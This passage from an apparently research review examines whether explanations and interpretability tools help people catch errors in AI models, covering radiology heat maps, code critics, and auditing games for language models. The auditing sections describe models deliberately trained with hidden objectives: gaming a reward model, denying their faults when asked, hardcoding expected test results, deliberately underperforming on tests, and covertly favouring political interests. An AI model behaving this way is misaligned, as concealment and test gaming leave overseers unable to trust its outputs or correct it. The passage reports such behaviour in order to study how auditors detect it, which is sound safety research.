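These experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove why explanations worked in some and failed in others, but some of the differences fit the results well.

When the heat map marks a spot on a circuit board, a factory worker can compare it with the same spot on a picture of a faultless product and see whether a component is missing. This check is quick and usually conclusive, like spotting a path through a wall in the maze experiments. A radiologist who looks at the marked area may find a faint shadow and still not know whether it is a lesion. A fraud analyst may have nothing to look at that would settle the question, and a senior colleague often has to phone the customer to find out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports the same general tendency for people to defer more to an AI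 when its output is harder to verify independently.

The factory map is also directly relevant to the worker's task, because she is checking the product for defects and the map marks a suspected one. Jabbour and colleagues' maps marked the bones of a patient who might have pneumonia, which revealed a defect in the model, but the clinician's job was to diagnose the patient. She had to work out what the map showed about the AI and then decide how much to rely on the AI's prediction.

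A heat map of this kind marks only what the model has found. It can expose a false alarm by highlighting healthy lung, but it can't show radiologists a lesion the model missed. The AI in the radiology experiment caught only 71.4% of the lesions, so the radiologists had to find the rest by examining the images themselves. They caught 90.4% with or without the heat map.

Time is probably part of the reason. At five seconds per product, nobody can inspect a whole circuit board thoroughly, so a mark on the right spot helps. Doctors in the study by Kayser and colleagues took 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, long enough to look at all of it, and the explanations added four to seven seconds of reading. But haste alone doesn't make heat maps useful for catching errors. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists took only about 11 seconds per X-ray, and heat maps didn't help them catch more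 errors.

The last difference is how accurate people were to begin with, compared with the AI. The factory AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, while workers who saw only its score managed 88.6%. They would have done better by accepting every prediction. The radiologists were also less accurate than the AI, at 79.1% against 82.2%. When the AI is better than the person, an explanation that makes the person agree more often tends to raise accuracy, whether or not it helps her recognise mistakes. With a biased model, agreeing more often does harm. With the shop's fraud model, it can't help much, because the system has already dealt with most of the orders that the model is confident about.

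The prediction alone may also provide most of the possible gain in accuracy, leaving little for the explanation to add. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant.

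### How far expertise protects people

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but much less than one might hope. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

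| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | d′ (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The d′ values count a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion as a catch, and an incorrect rating despite a right suggestion as a false alarm. They are minimum values because a reader could also reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. The three groups differed widely when the suggestion was wrong, although they did about equally well when it was right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct AI suggestions would therefore see little difference between the least and most experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

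Students, who have less experience, are also vulnerable to wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants first read X-rays alone and then saw an AI's heat map and verdict. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points for the whole group and 13.0 points for the students. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points for the whole group and 9.6 points for the students.

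Specialist training doesn't guarantee that experts will reject incorrect AI advice. The 2026 pilot study with nurses cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which substantial groups of radiologists, as well as doctors with less radiology experience, repeatedly followed incorrect advice. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and still adopted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. But the pilot study also cites Küper and colleagues (2025), whose 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement when classifying images. The nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, worked from short written cases, which may have made it harder to form a firm opinion of their own.

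Most of this evidence concerns how well experts resist wrong advice, and it does not establish whether expertise makes an explanation more useful. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study knew that pneumonia is a lung disease, which should have been enough for them to reject a diagnosis based on bones. Many of them may have lacked practice in treating a heat map as evidence about the model. A direct test would show the same planted errors to experts and novices, give half of each group an explanation, and see whether the experts' catch rate rises more. It would also need a group of experts trained in how such maps go wrong, because clinical experience doesn't teach that.

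## Experiments that plant faults in language models and their answers

A language model can write about anything, so an auditor has less idea what kind of output to inspect than with a classifier, which picks from a few labels. A fault may also appear only on one topic or with one kind of user. Researchers use two designs to test whether people can catch such faults. In an auditing game, they train a hidden behavior or objective into a model, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. In a critique study, they put a flaw into a single answer, and some reviewers get a written critique that lists possible problems.

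### Auditing games with human teams

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to score highly with its reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the success to sparse autoencoders, one of several techniques in the game. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a short list of active features, each described in words. If a feature about reward scores became active in a conversation about cooking, for example, an auditor would have a clue to the hidden objective.

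Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The result also doesn't measure how much the tools helped, which would require comparing many similar teams with and without them. Such an experiment is hard to arrange because auditors are scarce and nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer.

Auditors with black-box access can only send the model text and read its replies. White-box access also lets them inspect the activity inside the model, which they need to do to use a sparse autoencoder. In a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues also describe, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) points out that outside auditors generally get only black-box access before a model's release.

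### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Bricken and colleagues, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), made Marks and colleagues' game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach from one model to 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in four versions of the same language model. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that showed it and two from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behaviour when asked, and this training worked better in one version of each pair.

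The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was correct. The researchers ran 16 investigations per model and tool, so each percentage in the table comes from 896 investigations.

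| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing answers with a given opening, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

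The three best tools only make the model write more text and more varied text, so they need no access to its internals. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them.

Five of the tools in the study, including honesty steering, read or changed the model's internal activity. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the half of the models trained more effectively not to admit their faults, they lowered it by almost four points, and on the rest they made little difference. Over all 56 models, the average effect was close to zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of the harm, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted time on them. The reported figures imply that the other four tools raised the success rate by about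 three points on average.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models, although they helped in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when a sparse autoencoder showed it features about AI governance. Other tools worked better: the auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 investigations with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity) and in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools.

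The auditor sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The data scientists who saw a spike at age 38 but didn't recognise it as a data error had the same difficulty. A more capable auditor, human or automated, might get more out of the same tools, so these figures are weak evidence about what expert teams could do with those tools.

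The scoring was also generous. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study has no false-alarm rate, and nine wrong guesses out of ten did not lower an auditor's score. An auditor could score some hits without investigating, by listing the ten most common faults of language models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test in which false findings did count. A language model examined 32 clinical prediction models using only their predictions. It found the planted flaws in 96% of the runs, but many of the problems it reported failed a check against the model. A hospital that saw only the 96% figure would underestimate the time it would spend on problems that don't exist.

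### Flawed answers and written critiques

In a critique study, the explanation is a text about what may be wrong with an answer. This uses the term "explanation" a little loosely, because a critique needn't explain why the model gave that answer, though it can still help a reviewer.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid reviewers to look for faults in short summaries of long texts. Each summary was supposed to cover one aspect of the text. In one example, a story about a hard-working king ends with "Thank you king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The summary says the story is set in a medieval kingdom, and a critique points out that the setting is a video game.

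For each text, a worker wrote one honest summary and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect, and recorded the flaw. A language model wrote a third summary. Reviewers listed as many faults as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the same model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The table shows how their lists compared with the deliberate flaws. Its last row is derived from the two rows above it.

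| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid faults listed per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The two catch rates each have a standard error of about five points, so the true gain is probably between about 4 and 32 points. Reviewers needed little extra time to achieve it.

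Saunders and colleagues note that the share of valid faults hardly changed, which suggests that the critiques didn't make reviewers accept faults uncritically. But people with critiques listed more faults overall, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose by about 70%. Whether the extra valid faults justify the extra invalid ones depends on how the list is used. Someone who checks each fault before fixing it loses a little time on an invalid one. If the list only serves to lower the summary's rating, invalid faults do direct harm. Reviewers with critiques did rate the model's own summaries lower (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6), but nobody knows how many of those summaries were sound, so the lower ratings could reflect better detection or greater suspicion.

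Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues studied computer code instead of summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three tries. The researchers trained a new critic, CriticGPT, on such cases and set some aside for testing.

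CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors who reported a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The result shows that a program can outperform such reviewers at finding inserted bugs, but it doesn't show how much a critique helps a reviewer.

The main comparison for that question used naturally occurring bugs that an earlier reviewer had already caught. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews 60% of the time, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes as people with CriticGPT outperforming those without it. This preference is a much looser measure than a catch rate, because the contractors judged the whole review, including its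 style and length.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used a stricter measure and found no clear benefit. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Being more suspicious in general doesn't help with this choice because it counts equally against both solutions, so the share of correct picks measures only how well people tell them apart. Critiques did not significantly raise that share. They mostly missed the bug, so they gave reviewers little help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, which got only one attempt per solution, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems correctly.

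### Faults that a critique invents

A critique names a specific fault that the reader can check, while a heat map only marks a region and leaves the reader to work out whether anything is wrong there. In one of the coding tasks, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check, which a reviewer can prove by trying "/safedir2".

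Critiques can name a fault that isn't there. A heat map can also mislead people, for example by highlighting a hospital tag that a sound model ignores, but it doesn't label the tag a defect. An invented bug comes with a confident description and often a proposed repair. CriticGPT made three comments on some encryption code written by a person, and McAleese and colleagues say that at least one was invented. A reviewer who doesn't know the encryption library would have trouble telling which.

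Invented bugs and petty objections were much more common in CriticGPT's reviews than in those that people wrote alone. Reviews that people wrote with CriticGPT's help fell in between. These reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own, and their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT therefore found most of the bugs that these joint reviews caught, while the people mainly removed bad comments, though not all of them. OpenAI acknowledges that reviewers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about an invented bug.

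McAleese and colleagues also found that critics that caught more real bugs tended to invent more, and that they could adjust this tradeoff by making the reviews longer or shorter. This is like moving the threshold in signal detection theory, so a critic's catch rate is hard to interpret without its rate of invented bugs.

The same trade-off complicates one of the paper's more striking results. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the difference surely comes from real faults that the first reviewer missed. But the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem, so the two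 groups of answers may differ in quality. And because nobody planted the faults, an invented fault that persuaded the reviewer would count as a success for the critic.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later code reviewer that OpenAI built for everyday use. They deliberately gave up some catches to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected value, which they define as

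P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and an incorrect comment wastes another 20. If 60% of the comments are correct, each comment saves her 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes on average. If only 30% are correct, each comment loses her 6 minutes on average, so she would be better off without the tool.

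In practice, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of the other comments may have identified real but minor problems that developers left alone, and some of the changes may have been unnecessary. The figure comes from ordinary use, with no planted bugs and no comparison group. Trębacz and colleagues also warn of overreliance, since teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Human reviewers may likewise assume that a critique is complete when it lists some faults but omits the worst one.

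### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Like errors planted in classifiers, faults deliberately trained into a language model or edited into its answers may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

There is good evidence that planting a fault through narrow training often leaves traces that make it easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of 33 models before and after each was trained on one narrow subject. Even on unrelated text, the difference revealed the subject, and an automated auditor that used it did much better than one with only black-box access. Ordinary training mixes many subjects and aims, so it should leave much weaker traces of each.

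Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a habit in a language model affects how easily interpretability tools can reveal it. They used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless habits, which were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, each habit showed up about equally often across methods. The tools still revealed the habit much more easily in some models than in others. It was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's general training data, which is closer to how a natural habit would arise. None of the other methods consistently made the habits easiest or hardest to find.

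A tool's success rate in an auditing game therefore depends heavily on how the researchers made the models. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, the average success rate across their tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in medical language models with planted behaviours, measures of a model's realism correlated with how easily auditors could find the behaviour, although the study can't show that realism caused the difference.

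In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on faults that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, then edit each prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model said that a short function for picking a random number would give a result between 2 and 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

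Another AI agent had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a third tool that describes a model's internal activity in prose had all helped in earlier auditing games. Here, none improved the predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of the main models tested or for any of three families of AI predictor.

Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted habit often shows up as a topic that doesn't belong in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. But the cause of a natural fault is usually something in the prompt itself, such as the name "max". The tools' output included the names and the number range but hardly ever a link between them. The third tool's output contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

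The comparison with auditing games is imperfect because both the task and the faults changed. The predictor had to judge a proposed cause, which is closer to forward simulation than to finding an unknown fault. A tool that does poorly at this might still give an auditor the first hint that something is wrong. No people took part, either. Even so, a team that plans to use these tools on an ordinary model has little reason to expect the success rates seen with planted faults.

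For edited answers, by contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble with inserted bugs than with natural ones. The contractors had tried to make their bugs subtle, whereas reviewers had already caught every natural bug in the comparison. The sample therefore excluded natural bugs that nobody had noticed, which may be harder to find than either kind. Inserted bugs also differ from natural ones in type. Because CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, it tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them.

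## From noticing an error to acting on it

For the engineer with the knee X-rays, getting from an odd-looking heat map to a better model takes five steps:

1. She notices that something is wrong.
2. She locates it. The map is bright on the tag in the corner.
3. She names the cause, which is that the tag went with arthritis in the training data.
4. She chooses a remedy, such as cropping out the tags and retraining.
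5. The outcome improves, meaning that the new model is more accurate on patients from other hospitals.

People can get stuck at any of these steps. Many of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed noticed something suspicious but still leaned towards deploying the model. The automated auditor in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues found features related to programming contests but never worked out that the model was cheating on them. Even a sensible remedy can fail. If the tagged X-rays all came from one old scanner, a network retrained without the tags might learn to recognise the scanner's grain instead.

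Some steps can also be skipped. An engineer who refuses to release the model because its maps look odd has protected patients without knowing the cause. Ratings of whole models measure little more than that decision. Repairing a model usually requires more of the steps, though not always all of them.

### What makes an explanation actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability research. They count only decisions that people would not have made without those insights. If the engineer's company routinely crops every X-ray, the heat map didn't lead her to crop out the tags, even if it showed them clearly. To establish that an explanation was actionable, a study therefore needs a comparison group that decides without it.

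They grade how specific an action is (concreteness) and how well the evidence supports it (validation). These criteria correspond roughly to the last two steps of the sequence. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is low on both, while exact but untested instructions are high only on concreteness.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods for repairing a model with ordinary alternatives, such as a better prompt or further training, as well as with each other. For the engineer, the alternative would be to test the model on X-rays without tags, which might reveal the fault faster than any map. For people who use a model's outputs, the proposed test is whether explanations improve their decisions, their speed or how appropriately they rely on the model.

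Studies can easily fall short of this standard. One of the paper's own examples of work that supports deployment decisions is a competition in which Casper and colleagues planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in image classifiers. Tools generated pictures of what the networks responded to, and people who saw the pictures detected 49% of the backdoors. That is a good detection rate for a hard task, but it covers only the early steps and can't show that anybody made a different decision about deployment.

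### A questionnaire and a catalogue

Running a study all the way to the outcome is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to measure actionability. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, offer a questionnaire. They drew on instruments from other fields, including one that rates leaflets for patients, and cut 22 candidate questions down to seven. The person rates whether the information:

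- is clear and easy to understand
- helps her understand the reasons for the decision
- is relevant to her circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- lets her identify and correct misunderstandings about her situation
- lets her identify at least one feasible action
- lets her break an action down into explicit steps.

Researchers tested a questionnaire for rating how actionable an explanation is. The 165 online participants saw explanations of loan decisions and of predictions about which employees would resign. One group saw pairs of explanations and picked the more actionable one, without being told what "actionable" meant. They preferred directive explanations, which recommend specific steps, to counterfactuals, and counterfactuals to descriptions of a typical case. A separate group rated the same explanations with the questionnaire.

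The questionnaire's seven questions, asked in two settings, give 14 comparisons between any two kinds of explanation. Directives differed from typical cases in 12 of them, but from counterfactuals in only three, two of which came from the question about explicit steps. So the questionnaire detects large differences but mostly misses a smaller one that people saw when they compared the explanations side by side.

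The bigger problem for error detection is that the questionnaire is meant for people who want a different decision. Singh and colleagues define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. That suits a rejected loan applicant, but not someone checking whether the model is sound. Suppose a loan model wrongly relies on the applicant's postcode. "Move to the next district by June" is clear, feasible and has a deadline, so it could score well on several questions while leaving the fault in place. Only the question about misunderstandings comes close to covering errors, and it concerns errors about the applicant, not errors in the model.

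The ratings measure perceived rather than actual actionability, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody in the study went on to change a decision. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, doctors ranked written explanations first, although heat maps combined with text helped them more. Relying on a survey of those doctors might well have led to the wrong choice of format.

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI system, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each looked at a mock-up of the system's screen and described what they would do with the information on it. The resulting catalogue links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. For example, users who see which variables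 the model used might compare its output with their own knowledge or consult a colleague. A designer can look up which actions a piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take them.

Thirteen of the 60 actions take place within the AI system, such as requesting more information, and 17 take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The other 30 are mental, such as recognising an option or setting expectations. Mental actions came up 2,190 times in the interviews, and the other two groups came up 470 times combined.

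Counting mental actions makes sense because the first three steps of the sequence are mental, but it makes "action" a very broad category. One doctor said that seeing the model's variables would make her trust the system more, and the catalogue lists this as something she does with the explanation. If the model has a planted error, more trust is a bad outcome. "Change a decision" is similarly ambiguous, because it covers both a doctor who corrects a wrong dose and one who abandons a right one.

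The mock-up also had no working buttons, so the catalogue records only what people said they would do. People who say they would phone a colleague about a doubtful recommendation may not do so at the end of a long shift. The catalogue is useful for deciding which actions a study should watch for, but only the study can show whether users take those actions and whether doing so helps.

### Changing the data or the input

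Some researchers have let people act on explanations and measured the result. Bhattacharya and colleagues had 70 healthcare professionals each edit a model's training data and retrain the model. They compared a dashboard that explained the data, one that explained the model and one that combined the two, and the combined dashboard beat both of the others. This is consistent with noticing an error and acting on it being separate steps. Information about the model can show that it relies on something odd, but to edit the data a person also needs to know which records are responsible. Because the study compared only dashboards with explanations, it can't show what the same people would have achieved without one. Other researchers later repeated the study with a language model in place of the professionals.

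In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues asked people to edit a model's input. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with almost 90% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. Participants guessed the model's answer for each review, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't invent rude staff. The model's confidence updated as they typed.

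The study had 173 participants, about 25 per group. Each worked through 20 practice reviews, which had highlighted words except in the control groups, and then 10 test reviews without highlights, so the test measured what people had learned about the model. The table covers the groups that worked with BERT, a neural language model. Two of these groups saw highlights from a "student", a simple word-weighting model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT. One of the two also saw a list of the student's 20 most indicative words for each class.

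| Explanation during practice | Guessed BERT's answer | Flipped its answer, practice | Flipped its answer, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Student's highlights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Student's highlights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses about what the model would answer. Yet those who had seen the word list flipped the model's answer in the test two and a half times as often as the control group. A study that measured only forward simulation would have found no significant benefit from the word list. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because people need to know how all the words in a review add up to predict an output, but only a few words that matter to change it.

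The people with LIME highlights acted on them. The first word they replaced in a review was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time, compared with 43% to 51% in the other groups for which the paper reports this figure. LIME would therefore have ranked first if the only measure were whether people used the explanation, but these people's edits achieved no more than those of people with no highlights.

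The word list may have worked because it described the whole model. Highlights apply to only one review, but people can remember that a certain word makes the model more likely to call a review fake. The student agreed with BERT on only about 88% of reviews, yet it helped people more than methods that analysed BERT directly.

Participants learned to fool the model, and none of them repaired it. A hotel that writes its own reviews could use the same knowledge. The experiment shows that people can use an explanation to act effectively, but not that they recognised the model's dependence on irrelevant words as a fault. The researchers hadn't planted a fault for them to find.

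### Adjusting the model itself

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning practitioners direct control over a model's internal activity. The model was CLIP, which matches images with text. A sparse autoencoder split its activity into components, and a table ranked the components by how much each had contributed to the prediction, with example images to show what each one responds to. In the first phase of each task, participants could only read this table. In the second they got a slider for each component, which changed its activity a to

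a′ = a(1 + m),

where m runs from −1 (the component is switched off) to 1 (its activity doubles). They could then run the prediction again and see what changed.

In one task, words written across a picture overrode what it showed, so that a banana came out as a zebra. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status. Scored by the steps of the sequence, the results look like this:

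| | Words in the picture | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified a responsible component | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average attempts needed | 2.1 | 1.5 |

More people corrected the prediction than understood the fault behind it. One participant fixed the zebra task on the fourth try by moving sliders and watching the result, without recognising the fault. Another saw the problem but not the component causing it, and turned up the components for bananas instead.

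That second correction fixed the prediction, but the model still reads words off pictures. The screen displayed the true label, and anyone who knows that the answer is "banana" can push the model towards bananas, but somebody has to know the right answer for the next picture too. Switching off the component that responds to text is better because it tests whether that component caused the error. Seven of the eight participants tried switching off components they suspected, but they did this for one image at a time. Three of them pointed out that correcting one prediction may not generalise, and three worried that changing one component could disturb others.

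Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the faults were obvious and that a 100% success rate makes it impossible to compare tools. They also always gave the tasks in the same order and the table before the sliders, so practice may explain some of the results. With only the table, people who trusted the explanation did so because it looked plausible, but after using the sliders, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded. Sliders can therefore help with the third step, naming the cause, even when the correction itself is worth little.

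### Knowing about a hazard and failing to correct the answer

A test without human participants shows how hard it can be to act on a noticed error. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard needing urgent attention, such as a dangerous drug interaction. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught 65 of the 144 hazards and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

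The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell hazards from harmless cases. Its AUC was 0.982, meaning it almost always scored a hazard above a harmless case. The researchers subtracted the model's 45% catch rate from this figure and reported a 53-percentage-point gap between the hazard information inside the model and its answers. But an AUC and a catch rate aren't comparable. On d′, a common scale for how well each separates hazards from harmless cases, the probe scores about 3.0 and the model's answers about 0.9, which is still a large gap.

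The probe detects hazards rather than the model's errors, and a signal meant to separate missed hazards from caught ones reached an AUC of only 0.814. The probe's success at detecting hazards may also be partly spurious, because the cases came from two sources. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients' care. A probe that recognised only which source a text came from would have an AUC of about 0.83.

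Basu and colleagues next tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' internal activity. The table shows the best result for each method and a control that changed concepts at random. The first two rows are for Steerling-8B, a model whose activity passes through a layer of named medical concepts.

| Change | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
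| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push from "missed" towards "caught", layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push from "missed" towards "caught", layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Random interference fixed the most missed hazards, 31%, but it also broke 62% of the correct detections. A correction rate should therefore be reported with the rate of correct detections broken, just as a catch rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. The sparse autoencoder had 3,695 features associated with hazards, but forcing the top 20 to the levels typical of caught hazards changed no detections, so a feature can reliably indicate a hazard without controlling the answer.

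The last two rows use nearly the same method at neighbouring layers. The researchers took the average difference in the model's activity between caught and missed hazards and added a multiple of it while the model wrote its answer. The better version fixed 24% of the missed hazards and would raise the number caught from 65 to 80 of 144. At half that strength, adding this direction helped while adding a random one did more harm than good, so the direction seems to carry some information. However, the researchers appear to have calculated it from the same cases they tested it on, which would inflate the result. The main comparison also leaves out the harmless cases, so it can't show whether the model got better at identifying hazards or just flagged more cases of every kind.

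The results also depend on how the study defines an error. It used a keyword search to decide whether an answer had flagged a hazard, and the search often missed advice phrased in the third person. With a refined search, Qwen's catch rate before any correction rises from 45% to 73%, so around 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards may not have been missed. Basu and colleagues argue that the keyword search treated corrected and uncorrected answers alike, which is fair, but some of the 19 repairs could still be changes of wording.

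They conclude that current methods don't reliably turn knowledge of a model's internals into corrected answers, and the evidence supports that for these two fairly small models. The internal signal may still be useful. They suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. This doesn't require the model to change its answer, and it might work much better.

### Whether understanding needs a use

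Not everyone agrees that interpretability should be judged by what people do with it. Orgad and colleagues cite Bau's 2025 essay *In Defense of Curiosity*, which argues for curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. Work by Geva and colleagues in 2021 gives this argument some support. They described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that stores associations. They recommended no specific action, but their work helped lead others to methods for editing the facts a model has learned.

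In reply, Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary and ask only that the field keep track of what its insights make possible. They add that applying an insight is a good way to test it, because a supposed mechanism that gives no control over the model may be an artefact of the analysis. The sparse autoencoder features in the clinical study are weak evidence for this concern, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on only 400 cases and tried it at a single layer.

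Bau's argument is about which research to fund, and a method may take years to become useful. The argument is much weaker for a hospital deciding whether to show its radiologists a heat map next week. The radiologists will have to spend time reading the map for every patient, which is justified only if the map leads them to better decisions.

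## Simulated experts built from rules and trained models

The simplest simulated experts follow a rule a researcher wrote, while others learn from labelled examples to recognise a faulty model. Neither kind behaves much like a radiologist, but each can isolate one reason radiologists miss errors.

### A list of irrelevant features

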